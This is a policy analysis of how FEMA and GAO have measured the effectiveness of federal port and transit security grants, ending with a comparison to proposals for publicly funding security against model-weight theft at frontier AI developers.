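### Eight measures of administration

FEMA's attempt to develop measures of effectiveness had stalled by the time of GAO's 2011 port audit. A task force had drafted 11 measures in January 2010, but FEMA had baseline data for only two. Three others needed more data, and the remaining six needed further refinement or coordination with other federal agencies.

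In December 2010 FEMA moved the job of developing performance measures to a division that specialized in assessment, where the staff and a new director had to learn the program. The division considered different measures, but in October 2011 FEMA was still reviewing the drafts and had no plan or dates for putting any of them into use.

FEMA made faster progress on measures of its own administration. It finalized eight such measures in July 2011, while GAO was conducting the audit, and planned to collect baseline data in the fiscal 2012 grant cycle and set targets for 2013.

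| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grant money released within 300 days of award | Whether FEMA is holding up projects | Whether recipients then spend the money well |
| Share of awards whose projects FEMA monitors each year | How widely FEMA checks work against recipients' plans | What the checks find |
| Share of grant money covered by that monitoring | Whether FEMA checks the largest grants | Whether small grants go unchecked |
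| Share of awards whose finances FEMA monitors | How widely FEMA checks recipients' accounts | Whether the purchases work |
| Share of grant money covered by financial monitoring | How much spending FEMA examines | Whether the spending reduced risk |
| Share of corrective actions finished in the fiscal year FEMA issued them | Whether recipients fix financial problems promptly | How serious the problems were |
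| Share of awards processed within 150 days | How fast FEMA handles applications | Whether it chose good projects |
| Share of grants closed out within 120 days | Whether FEMA finishes its paperwork on time | Whether projects did what applicants promised |

All eight measures could be used for a grant program unrelated to security, and the program could score perfectly on every one without improving port security. They do address a real failure, since slow releases and reviews had kept hundreds of millions of dollars from reaching recipients.

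Tracking both awards and dollars makes sense. If FEMA had one grant of $10 million and nine of $100,000 and monitored only the large one, it would cover 92 percent of the money but 10 percent of the awards. The definitions are less careful. The titles of the financial measures refer to annual monitoring, but their description refers to monitoring every two years. For closeouts, the period starts at the end of the grant according to the title, but when the recipient gives notice according to the description. Under the measure of corrective actions, a port has almost a year to comply with an order it receives in October but only a few weeks if it receives the order in September.

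GAO found that, without a measure of effectiveness, the rate at which ports drew down their grant money had become the "de facto yardstick" for progress in securing them. This rate is a poor substitute because a port that quickly buys unsuitable equipment appears to make more progress than one that spends a year designing a system that works.

GAO recommended that FEMA and the Coast Guard set time frames and milestones for measures of effectiveness. The department agreed and promised "external measures" by January 1, 2012, but these were to assess only how well recipients administered their grants. It also promised measures of how the grants built and sustained "capabilities", the department's term for what a port or agency can do in an emergency.

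### What FEMA did after 2011

In February 2014, FEMA reported that it now tracked the share of awards it processed within 120 days and the share of money it released within 270 days, both tighter limits than in 2011. It said its performance had improved since 2012, though GAO's account includes no figures. In 2013, FEMA had also begun to record the percentages of port grant money used to build new capabilities and to sustain existing ones.

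GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because FEMA's efforts showed a commitment to meeting it. That was generous, since the two new percentages show only how FEMA divides its budget between new equipment and upkeep. A program that spent all its money on new boats would report 100 percent for new capabilities even if nobody could operate them.

In the same month, FEMA told GAO that it would not build the vulnerability index GAO had recommended in 2011, which would have credited ports for their security improvements. FEMA said that it lacked the resources to measure each year how much the grants had reduced each port's vulnerability, and that the Coast Guard's risk tool could not analyze projects that protect many assets at once. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented and warned that FEMA might be sending money to the wrong places or misjudging its progress.

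So one recommendation counts as a success and the other as a failure, although both depended on knowing what the grants had changed, and FEMA had in effect conceded that it did not know.

Little has been published about the port program's measures since 2014. GAO's 2025 audit lists the earlier GAO reports it drew on, and the latest one about the port grants is the 2011 audit. Data on purchases were also crude for much of this time. FEMA assigned each application to one of five categories: planning, organizing, equipping, training or exercising. A patrol boat and a camera could both count as equipping. The Coast Guard found these categories too broad for its own analysis and added more specific ones in 2021, so GAO could break down port spending by project type only from that year.

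### What the later audits examined

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress told GAO to review FEMA's management of the transit grants and to assess how the funded projects improved security. For its 2023 audit, GAO analyzed seven years of award data and interviewed every agency that had received a fiscal 2021 grant. Its objectives were to describe the types of projects and to evaluate how FEMA chose them and assessed risk. None of these objectives covers whether security improved, and FEMA could carry out all four of the audit's recommendations without measuring results. GAO still rates three of the four as only partially addressed.

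The 2025 port audit found that FEMA had not fully assessed its method of scoring applications. GAO compared FEMA's practice with federal internal-control standards, under which managers should monitor whether their procedures achieve their goals. GAO's recommendation that FEMA review every step of the method was still open in March 2026.

That review would show whether the money goes where FEMA intends, such as to high-risk ports or national priorities, but not what the money achieves. For example, FEMA might learn that its bonus doubled spending on cybersecurity, but not whether any port had become harder to hack.

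The audit's most favorable number is also a prediction. GAO calculated that from fiscal 2018 through 2024, 91 percent of port grant money, or $629.3 million, went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce one of their port's three main risks at least moderately. Reviewers scored the applications, which applicants had written to score well, before any work began.

FEMA could test the prediction by having reviewers score each project again after completion, on the same scale of 0, 1, 3 and 9. If projects first scored 9 averaged 3 the second time, FEMA would learn that its reviewers had been too optimistic, and perhaps about which kinds of projects. The second score would still be a judgment, but reviewers could inspect the finished project first.

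### The measures for fiscal 2026

FEMA's 2026 port notice lists six performance measures and no numerical targets. FEMA's transit notice lists five, each with a target.

| Subject | Port program | Transit program, with target |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Organizations achieving vulnerability reductions | Vulnerabilities reduced (100) |
| Physical protection | Organizations achieving vulnerability reductions at soft targets and crowded places | Hardening improvements completed (25) |
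| Awareness of activity on the water | Organizations achieving improvement projects | None |
| Patrols | None | Hours worked by dedicated surge forces (10,000) |
| Training | Maritime security training events each year; trainings on emerging threats such as small drones | Security personnel trained (1,000) |
| Exercises | Exercises conducted | Exercises conducted (10) |

The port measures for training and exercises are outputs. The two that refer to vulnerability reductions sound like outcomes, but FEMA's list of measures does not define a reduction or name anyone who must confirm one. Recipients write the performance reports on their own grants, so the count probably begins with their claims. A port might report a reduction because it installed a new firewall, without testing whether an intruder could still get in.

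The Captain of the Port would be an obvious choice to confirm the claims because the captain reviewed the project before the award. Some local agencies that guard port facilities under a formal agreement must promise to send the captain or the local security committee a progress report twice a year. Those reports cover the project's status, but FEMA could ask the captain to add a finding on whether the project closed the gap described in the application.

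Even if the reports are accurate, counting them discards much of their information. A terminal that fixes one minor flaw and a port authority that rebuilds its whole network each add one to the total. FEMA does not ask for the total as a share of recipients, so 50 organizations with reductions could mean 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 200. The measure of awareness on the water is even weaker, because an organization seems to qualify by completing a project, whether or not the project improves awareness.

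The measures also leave out much of what the program rewards. A port project can earn a 20 percent bonus by serving any of five national priorities. FEMA has separate measures for cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places, but none for election security, border enforcement or homeland security task forces. It also has no measure specifically for response vessels, which received more port money than any other type of project from fiscal 2021 through 2024.

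The transit program could at least miss its targets, but they look easy to meet if they apply to the whole program. FEMA expects to make 25 transit awards, so the target of 25 hardening improvements would average one per award. From fiscal 2015 through 2021, transit agencies received about $9.3 million a year for overtime and extra patrols. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would buy 93,000 hours a year, more than nine times the target. According to the notice, targets vary case by case, so FEMA may set different ones for individual agencies.

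Counting vulnerabilities rather than organizations gives some idea of scale, but it rewards easy fixes. One round of software updates might remove 100 minor flaws in an afternoon, while separating a train-control network from the office network might take a year and count as one fix. Weighting each fix by the harm an attacker could have done would correct this if someone other than the recipient assigned the weights.

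### The Port Risk Assessment Methodology

FEMA's main attempt to measure results at ports is the Port Risk Assessment Methodology, a tool it developed over several years with the Coast Guard and port authorities. According to GAO's 2025 audit, the tool is meant to measure how much the port grants reduce risk.

People who work in the port first supply information on its assets and risks, which the tool uses to set a baseline level of risk for the port area and display the results. FEMA expects them to update the information every year with changes in facilities, infrastructure, threats and relative risk. Over time, a port would build a history that it could compare with its grants. FEMA also hopes that ports will use the results to decide which projects to propose and to improve their plans for preventing and responding to incidents.

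This goes well beyond counting exercises, and a baseline is the right place to start, because a port that reports low risk after a grant may also have had low risk before it. But a change from the baseline does not by itself measure what the grant did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, as FEMA's risk model does.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk |
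|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.60 | 100 | 30 |
| After the grant, with a higher threat | 0.7 | 0.45 | 100 | 31.5 |
| After the grant, with threat held at the baseline | 0.5 | 0.45 | 100 | 22.5 |

The port's risk has risen since the baseline, even though its vulnerability has fallen by a quarter. To isolate the improvement, an analyst has to hold threat and consequence constant, as in the last row. The port may also have paid for some of the improvement itself, so the analyst would need to know what the port would have done without the grant.

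A more serious weakness is that the people who supply the data have an interest in the result. In its 2026 notice, FEMA tells ports that they may use the tool's results to "guide and justify" future grant projects. A port that overstates its risk at the start strengthens its case for money and leaves more room to report a reduction later. Local officials can overstate both without lying, since they naturally worry about their own port and think well of projects they chose.

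FEMA recommends that an organization with a port-wide mission, such as a port authority, lead the process and that other local partners take part. Broad participation may catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to correct a shared bias, because every participant may benefit from grants to the port. An outside check of a sample of entries, perhaps by the Coast Guard, would do more to correct that bias.

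The tool was still voluntary in fiscal 2026. FEMA says many potential recipients have completed the process and offers technical help to the rest. Ports that volunteer are probably better organized than those that don't, so their results may make the program look more effective than it is. A port can also stop updating when its results are poor. If FEMA wants to use the tool to judge the grants, it will have to require yearly updates, at least from ports that receive large awards.

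The transit program has a counterpart, the Public Transportation Risk Assessment Methodology. FEMA's 2026 transit notice makes closing the gaps identified through this methodology one of the program's objectives, but none of the five transit measures covers how many of those gaps agencies have closed.

### Measuring without an attack

FEMA told GAO that the effect of investments that reduce risk can be difficult to measure, but that it needs a measure to show what the port program achieves. Port officials also told GAO that security improvements are hard to quantify.

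The usual defense of programs like these is that attacks are too rare to count, which is correct for attacks themselves. Suppose each of the 131 port areas has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious attack in any year, and that the grants cut that chance in half. The probability of a decade with no attack anywhere is about 27 percent without the grants and about 52 percent with them. A decade without attacks would be only about twice as likely if the grants halved the risk as if they did nothing, which is weak evidence for a program that has spent billions.

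Ports can measure some results of a grant even if no attack occurs. A port can send a tester to climb its fence, time how long a patrol boat takes to reach a cruise terminal, or hire specialists to break into its network. If testers got into a terminal in 18 of 30 attempts before a grant and 6 of 30 afterward, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, and the port could learn this within months.

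Exercises are the easiest place to begin measuring results because the grants already pay for them. FEMA counts the exercises but does not include their results in its measures. It could ask each recipient to report how long responders took to arrive, whether radios worked between agencies, and whether guards noticed the simulated attacker. FEMA's transit notice already describes exercises as a way to test plans and find gaps.

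These tests have limits. Guards who know the date of a test will perform better than usual, so some tests should be unannounced. Testers may also lack the skill or determination of a real attacker, and a port that knows what FEMA measures may neglect everything else. Publishing the results could reveal weak points, but FEMA could release national totals and keep each port's results confidential, as it already does with sensitive parts of applications.

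FEMA would also need a comparison group, because response times might improve everywhere as boats and radios get better. It could use qualified projects that narrowly miss funding. In fiscal 2024, 297 qualified projects went unfunded, and some must have scored just below the winners. If FEMA tested sites just above and just below the cutoff before the awards and again two or three years later, a larger improvement at the funded sites would be reasonable evidence that the grants had helped.

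FEMA's own objection in 2014, that it lacked resources, is harder to dismiss. Its staff for the port grants is probably small, since 11 people worked on them in fiscal 2011, and it expects to make 200 port awards in fiscal 2026. But it does not have to test every port every year. If a round of tests cost $50,000 per port area, which is only an assumption, testing 20 areas a year would cost $1 million, about 1 percent of the port program's budget.

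## What evidence there is that security improved

FEMA has not run tests like these, so the evidence that ports and transit systems are safer consists of reviewers' predictions, recipients' accounts and studies of similar programs. Most of the favorable evidence comes from the port program, and GAO collected it for its 2025 audit.

### What reviewers expected

GAO found that 91 percent of port grant money went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce a main local risk. This figure is broad because it includes the full cost of any project that reviewers rated as having a moderate or significant effect on at least one of the port's three scenarios. A patrol boat that would moderately help against an attack on a ferry counts in full, even if it would do nothing about the other two.

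Among the ports that received the most money, the share that went to projects reviewers expected to do much about at least one of the three scenarios ranged from more than 99 percent in New York-New Jersey to 61 percent in New Orleans. The other projects in New Orleans received about $13 million of the port's $33.4 million. GAO explained that a project in a high-risk port can win funding solely because it serves national goals, or because the Captain of the Port ranks it highly.

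The share is high among funded projects partly because the same ratings make up 40 percent of the field review score. Judging whether FEMA chose well would require comparing it with the share among qualified projects that were not funded, which GAO does not report. The share also depends on what counts as addressing a weakness. According to the Coast Guard, every project it recommends addresses a weakness it has identified, as the law requires, so by that standard the share would be 100 percent.

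A reviewer's rating of a project is a prediction, and even an accurate prediction doesn't show what the grant achieved. A reviewer who gives a camera system the top rating can't know whether anyone will watch the screens at night, or whether the terminal would have bought the cameras without the grant.

### What ports and transit agencies report

GAO also interviewed members of nine of the 43 Area Maritime Security Committees, covering 32 port areas. People from all nine said the grants had reduced risk at their ports. They found the improvement hard to quantify but gave examples.

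| What port officials reported | Where | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk in the Coast Guard's risk analysis tool | Four ports | Local partners supply some of the ratings |
| Faster police response and better views of the waterway during exercises | Several ports | GAO gives no times or other figures |
| Fewer attempts to break in after the port built a barrier | One port | No similar port for comparison |
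| An arrest after someone dropped pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels | One location | Police might have caught the person anyway |
| Ferry cameras that helped police follow people of interest in several criminal incidents | One location | Shows a use against crime, not terrorism |

The pipe bomb case is the most striking because it involved a real attack. Eleven organizations had received grants for the cameras and boats used in the investigation. The equipment may have prevented further attacks by helping police find the person responsible, though it did not stop the bombs from falling.

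The lower risk ratings are the closest thing to a measurement of improved security. However, some of them come from local partners, who may have wanted the grant and may believe it helped. GAO does not report how far the ratings fell or whether anyone checked them.

Members of seven committees said the chance of a grant brings people to committee meetings, especially at small ports. The Coast Guard relies on these volunteers to share information and plan for attacks, so the chance of a grant could help even ports that never win one. The Coast Guard could check the effect on attendance by comparing attendance before and after a port becomes unlikely to win.

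GAO warned that it could not generalize from these interviews. It had picked places that received large amounts or won awards in most years, and many of the people it interviewed had applied for grants or received them. Officials in port areas that never won an award might be less enthusiastic. But the interviewees also complained about rising costs and worn-out equipment, so they did not only praise the program.

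GAO interviewed all 23 transit agencies that received a fiscal 2021 grant. Twenty named equipment such as cameras among their top security needs, and 16 named law enforcement. FEMA spends most of the transit money on these two categories, so the program seems to pay for what agencies want. But these answers don't show whether the spending improved security.

In a 2019 case study of New York City, FEMA concluded that four of its grant programs, including the port and transit grants, had played an important part in helping the city adapt to terrorist threats. The study covered the four programs together, so it can't show what either the port or the transit grants achieved. FEMA's *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (2020) examined more specifically whether investments after earlier plots and attacks had left the Port Authority better prepared for new ones. But FEMA is a poor judge of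 its own grants, because it says its case studies are meant to "demonstrate" how states and cities use grants to improve preparedness, and it presents the findings as success stories.

Reports by recipients' associations have the same problem. An association of cities funded by the Urban Area Security Initiative, the separate grant for large cities, published a report defending that program. The Daily Signal, the news site of the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the report had serious flaws in its method and was not independent. The Heritage Foundation has its own views on federal spending, but the objection about independence is sound, because the association's members stand to lose money if it concludes that the grants don't work. An association can still usefully collect examples from its members.

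### Whether the benefits are worth the cost

Even if the grants reduce risk, they may cost more than they save. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have made the best-known version of this argument about homeland security in general. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they put the increase in domestic security spending over the decade after September 11 at more than $1 trillion. They argued that officials had focused on worst cases and compared relative risks without asking how large the risks were in absolute terms.

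FEMA's port model is open to that criticism because its scores only rank ports against one another. They cannot show whether the danger at the top-ranked port justifies spending $16 million a year or nothing.

In an article for Slate, the two defined the benefit of a security measure as the chance of an attack, times the losses it would cause, times the fraction of that risk the measure removes. Since nobody knows the chance of an attack, they asked how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to pay for itself. Their answer was 1,667 a year, or more than four a day, on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010.

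Their later book, *Chasing Ghosts*, extended the analysis to policing and intelligence. *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014), a Conversable Economist blog post on their work, quotes their point that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, although Britain's internal threat may be greater. The economist Todd Sandler and his colleagues also compared five approaches to counterterrorism and found that costs far exceeded benefits in three of them, according to a newspaper article quoted in Schneier's *Cost/Benefit of Terrorism Security*. The article warned that the study relied heavily on assumptions because so little information was available.

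One reply is that a verdict on all homeland security spending doesn't show whether each part of it is worthwhile. An increase of $1 trillion over a decade averages $100 billion a year, and the port program costs about a thousandth of that. Fences at chemical terminals could be well worth their cost even if the spending as a whole is wasteful. An attack on a port could also cost far more than a car bomb. More than $5.4 trillion of economic activity a year depends on American ports, or almost $15 billion a day. Closing one port would cost much less than its share of that, since ships can divert and many goods can wait, but a long closure of a major harbor could plausibly cost billions.

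Another reply is that people may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house. This justifies some extra spending, but not an unlimited amount. A homeowner who would pay twice the expected loss for insurance would still refuse to pay a hundred times that loss.

### A break-even calculation for the port program

The same approach works for the port grants alone. The program breaks even when the reduction in the yearly chance of an attack, times the cost of the attack, equals what the program spends:

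required reduction in yearly chance = yearly cost of program ÷ cost of one attack

FEMA planned to award $95 million in port grants in fiscal 2026. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the program would have to cut the yearly chance of an attack by 0.95 percentage points to cover its cost ($95 million ÷ $10 billion).

| Cost of one attack | Required reduction in yearly chance | Same as preventing, on average |
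|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9.5 percentage points | One attack every 10.5 years |
| $10 billion | 0.95 percentage points | One attack every 105 years |
| $100 billion | 0.095 percentage points | One attack every 1,050 years |

Suppose that without the grants, American ports as a whole would face a 2 percent chance each year of a $10 billion attack. The grants would have to prevent almost half of such attacks to be worth their cost. If the chance were only 0.5 percent, the program would not be worth its cost even if it prevented every attack.

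To justify the grants, the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack without them would have to be at least 9.5 percent. That seems too high, because it implies about two such attacks on American ports every 20 years. The case for the program therefore depends mainly on very costly attacks, or on many smaller benefits added together. The required chance in the $100 billion row is low, but an attack that large is probably also much rarer than one costing $10 billion.

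The calculation leaves out several costs and harms. With a 25 percent match from recipients, the projects cost about $127 million, which raises the required reduction for a $10 billion attack to 1.27 percentage points. Owners also pay for upkeep after the grant ends. Police who are guarding a terminal can't investigate burglaries. *Effects of Law Enforcement's Focus on Counterterrorism/Homeland Security*, a study of five big-city police agencies, set out to estimate the value of such lost police work from the cost of crime. The inconvenience of security can also do harm. Mueller and Stewart attribute some 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 to fear of flying and the nuisance of extra airport screening, presumably because people drove instead.

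However, the calculation excludes benefits unrelated to terrorism. Fire boats can put out ordinary fires, radio networks help in hurricanes, and cameras help catch thieves. If these uses were worth $40 million a year, terrorism prevention would have to justify only the remaining $55 million, and the required reduction for a $10 billion attack would fall to 0.55 percentage points.

The calculation also treats the program as a single purchase. If the best projects provide most of the protection, the program as a whole could break even while its last $20 million is wasted. A funder deciding whether to expand or cut a program needs to know what the last projects achieve, which can't be determined from the average across all projects.

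### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody knows how much the grants reduce the chance of an attack, although the program's cost is known and a range of losses from an attack is easy to assume.

Attack counts are weak evidence of whether the grants improved security. GAO's 2023 audit cites a count by the Mineta Transportation Institute, a research center in California, of 20 fatal attacks on public surface transportation in the United States since 2016, half of them in 2020 and 2021. Attacks became more frequent even though the transit grants ran throughout that period. This does not show that the grants failed, because the count may include violence they were not designed to stop, and there might have been more deaths without them.

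The effect of the grants is hard to separate from that of the security rules introduced at the same time. The 2002 law that authorized port grants also created the system of port security plans, and the Coast Guard requires many facilities to protect themselves whether or not they win a grant. If a terminal put up a fence in 2005, it may have done so because of the law and used the grant only to pay for it. Canada introduced its port grants in similar circumstances. The Government of Canada's *Marine Security Contribution Program* page describes a five-year, C$115 million fund that paid 75 percent of project costs while new regulations required ports to have approved security plans. FreightWaves' *Canada spends C$42 million on latest round of security projects* reported that the fund was modeled on the American one. Anyone who compared Canadian ports before and after the fund began would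 credit it with improvements that the regulations required.

Local budgets change too, and most transit agencies have other money for security. They generally have to spend 1 percent of another federal grant, the Urbanized Area Formula Grant, on security projects. Congress provided $33.5 billion for that grant over fiscal 2022 through 2026, so the 1 percent comes to about $67 million a year, or three-quarters the size of the transit security program. If a subway became safer in those years, either grant could have been responsible.

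Some recipients may depend more on FEMA's money. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey gets nearly all its revenue from tolls, fees and rents and none from taxes, which limits what it can spend on security, according to FEMA. A grant is more likely to pay for something new there than at an oil company's terminal, so an average across all recipients could hide a large difference between recipients.

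### Studies of similar grants and measures

*Department of Homeland Security Preparedness Grants*, a 2016 summary by the Congressional Research Service, still listed the effectiveness of these grants as a major open issue. Researchers have since studied the Urban Area Security Initiative, the program most similar to the port and transit grants.

*Predicting the impact of urban area security initiative funding on terrorist incidents* (Nash, 2017) examined terrorist incidents in seven urban areas from 1970 to 2010. Nash used an intervention analysis to test whether the number of incidents changed after the Urban Area Security Initiative grants began in 2003, allowing for the earlier pattern. Incidents had been declining overall, but she found no statistically significant effect of the grants in any of the seven areas.

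This is weak evidence that the grants failed, because attacks were so rare. Suppose a city averaged one incident every two years. From 2003 through 2010 it would average four incidents without the grants, and two if the grants halved the rate. But a city where the grants did nothing would still have two or fewer about 24 percent of the time, so a drop from four to two would not be statistically significant. A significant drop would also have been hard to attribute to the grants, since the Department of Homeland Security itself opened in 2003.

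*An Analysis on the Impact of the Urban Area Security Initiative* (Ayers, 2021), a master's thesis, compared funding from 2006 to 2010 with attacks from 2011 to 2015. Urban areas that received money had more incidents afterward, which the thesis calls a "blowback effect", but it found no effect on fatal attacks or casualties. The Department of Homeland Security gives the money to cities it thinks terrorists are likely to attack, so the additional incidents may only mean that its threat ratings were right.

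Researchers studying physical barriers have had more attacks to analyze. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) evaluated the West Bank Barrier, which Israel began building in 2002 to stop suicide bombers. Sections were built at different times, so the researchers could compare the timing and location of attacks from 1999 to 2011 with the progress of construction. They found that the barrier and the security measures around it prevented suicide bombings and other attacks, and that few if any attacks moved elsewhere.

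This study is the best evidence here that hardening can work against determined attackers. Its design is better than a single before-and-after comparison because the effects of a nationwide event would not follow the barrier's construction from section to section. But the study can't separate the barrier's effect from that of the patrols and checkpoints that came with it. The result also may not apply to a port fence, because a continuous barrier blocks a whole region, while an attacker who finds one terminal fenced can try the next.

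Two other studies looked for displacement after September 11. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no evidence that better security inside the United States pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. Enders and Sandler (2005) used data on international terrorism from 1968 to 2003 and found no general shift of attacks to low-income countries after 2001, though they had expected one.

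These findings weaken the claim that hardening targets merely moves attacks elsewhere, but they concern moves between countries. Attackers who would not go abroad for a softer target might still choose a nearby port, and national totals would not show that shift. For port grants, the risk of displacement probably depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to attack New York may choose another target there, while a criminal group that will extort any port with weak software can switch ports with almost no effort.

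### A test using the 2024 applications

A study could compare projects on either side of the funding line in the fiscal 2024 round, when FEMA funded 326 projects and gave nothing to 297 others that reviewers judged qualified. This design is this report's suggestion, and neither FEMA nor GAO has proposed it.

Comparing all funded applicants with all unfunded ones would be misleading, because FEMA favors high-risk ports and the two groups already differed before the grants. The closest matches are in port areas that hit their funding caps. In Los Angeles-Long Beach, every project had the same risk score and needed an effectiveness score of at least 26 to win. A project that scored 27 and was funded is probably much like one that scored 25 and was not.

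Evaluators would have to leave out projects picked by judgment, such as those the Coast Guard recommended from the 5 percent set-aside and those a Captain of the Port moved up or down. They should also check that projects on either side of the funding line were similar in type, cost and applicant. Because FEMA can choose among several sets of caps, the line might not fall entirely by chance.

As a first step, evaluators would survey rejected applicants by telephone, asking whether they went ahead with their projects anyway, using their own money, another grant or a later award from this program. If 40 percent did, at most about 60 percent of the funded projects near the funding cutoff exist because of the grant. The survey would cost little and would show how often grants replace other funding, which the cost match does not show.

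The second step is to test the sites. Recipients have until about August 2027 to finish their 2024 projects, so testing could start that autumn. Each test should match the project's purpose, such as an attempted break-in at a terminal that applied for cameras. Testers should not know which sites won grants, which is easy to arrange for network tests but harder for boats because a new boat is difficult to hide.

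A test this size could detect large effects but not small ones. If each site either passes or fails, and about half pass overall, a study with 60 sites on each side of the line would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 26 percentage points. With all 623 projects, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points, but the two groups would be less alike. A sensible plan is to start with sites near the line and widen the sample only if the results stay similar.

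Two problems would remain. First, nobody tested these sites before the 2024 awards, so evaluators would have to judge their starting condition from applications and Coast Guard inspection records. In a later round, FEMA could test sites before making awards. Second, funded projects can also protect unfunded sites. If a funded patrol boat protects a terminal whose application failed, that terminal will do better in the test, and the grant will seem less effective than it was. Evaluators could reduce this bias by analyzing projects with a port-wide benefit separately.

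The results could then go into the break-even calculation. Suppose testers get past 55 percent of the unfunded sites and 30 percent of the funded ones. If a typical site faces a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attempted attack that would cost $1 billion if it succeeded, the grant prevents an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $25,000 a year. The average port project from fiscal 2021 through 2024 received about $254,000. If the equipment lasts ten years, the grant costs about $25,400 a year, so the project would roughly break even before counting the recipient's share and upkeep.

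## What this record means for funding security at AI developers

Like port terminals, the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers) are private, but much of the harm from a break-in would fall on other people. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the federal government pay for part of these developers' security.

The main worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers computed during training that determine how the model behaves. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for that work and can remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it noted other breaches at leading AI companies.

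In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which graded defenses by the attackers they could stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

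Several groups have since tried to turn these levels into detailed standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level. Lisa Thiergart also belongs to a task force of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and national security leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centers. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft on the gaps in current protection. All of these documents are voluntary guidance.

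### Who would use public money

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, makes the most expensive proposal. Nevo wants a national program to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years. The government would pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware and for small pilot facilities. It would then lead the construction of full-scale secure data centers, which it would own and run with private partners, at a cost of "tens of billions". Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and that those spending heavily on security fall behind their rivals.

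*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government share the cost of measures that mainly protect national security, so that companies do not bear "disproportionate costs." The government could fund shared infrastructure, offer tax incentives, or promise to buy from developers that reach a verified security level. Leaders in industry, government and civil society interviewed for the paper ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among possible security priorities.

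Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could achieve SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, while SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. If they are right, the case for public money is strong for SL5 but weak for SL3. Part of SL5 may be achievable sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that proven technology is already good enough for secure facilities that only run finished models, if operators accept fixed software and limited outside connections.

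Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits security for AI developers. They disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations, and RAND's peer reviewers knew this when they assessed the paper. This conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong, but a funder should get cost estimates from someone who does not sell these services.

*Special Compute Zones* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the government help AI developers with energy instead of paying for their security directly. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for very large data centers, and developers would have to invest in security in return. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for federal research funding because companies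 tend to neglect work with no immediate commercial use.

OpenAI has also asked for public support, but for a different purpose. In a 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed grants, cost-sharing and loans for suppliers of materials and grid equipment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Who prefers mandates or private payment

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to raise security. They expect government-enforced standards to improve security the most, because these would cover every high-risk developer, but also to cost industry the most. A federal purchasing requirement would cover only companies that want government business. An industry certification program would probably set weaker standards to attract members, and voluntary cooperation would leave protection uneven.

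*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their protections to the government under rules that could tighten as models improve. Intelligence agencies would provide advice and support at the highest levels. The government would supply expertise that companies cannot buy, and companies would pay for their own equipment.

Critics of subsidies would attach conditions to money the government already provides. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls for strict requirements for data centers that receive federal support, and says the requirements should not be used to justify more funding. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites the 19th-century railroads, whose owners kept the profits while the government took on the risk.

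None of these proposals seems to draw on the port or transit grants. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. RAND made the closest comparison, using terrorism preparedness after September 11 as an analogy for resilience to AI risks. That analogy concerns society's ability to cope with AI rather than paying developers to guard their models.

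### Where the comparison with ports fails

The economic argument for these grants applies well to AI developers. Clinton, the president of the Internet Security Alliance, calls a large share of the benefit of any firm's security "an externality the firm cannot capture". Similarly, much of the benefit of a camera that protects a whole harbor goes to others besides the firm that installs it.

Port applicants must already comply with maritime security rules, and the Coast Guard can inspect them, but American AI developers appear to face no comparable federal rule for protecting model weights. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, but each developer chooses its own level of protection. The European Union's AI Act has a binding but vague requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity,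 which applies to the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure.

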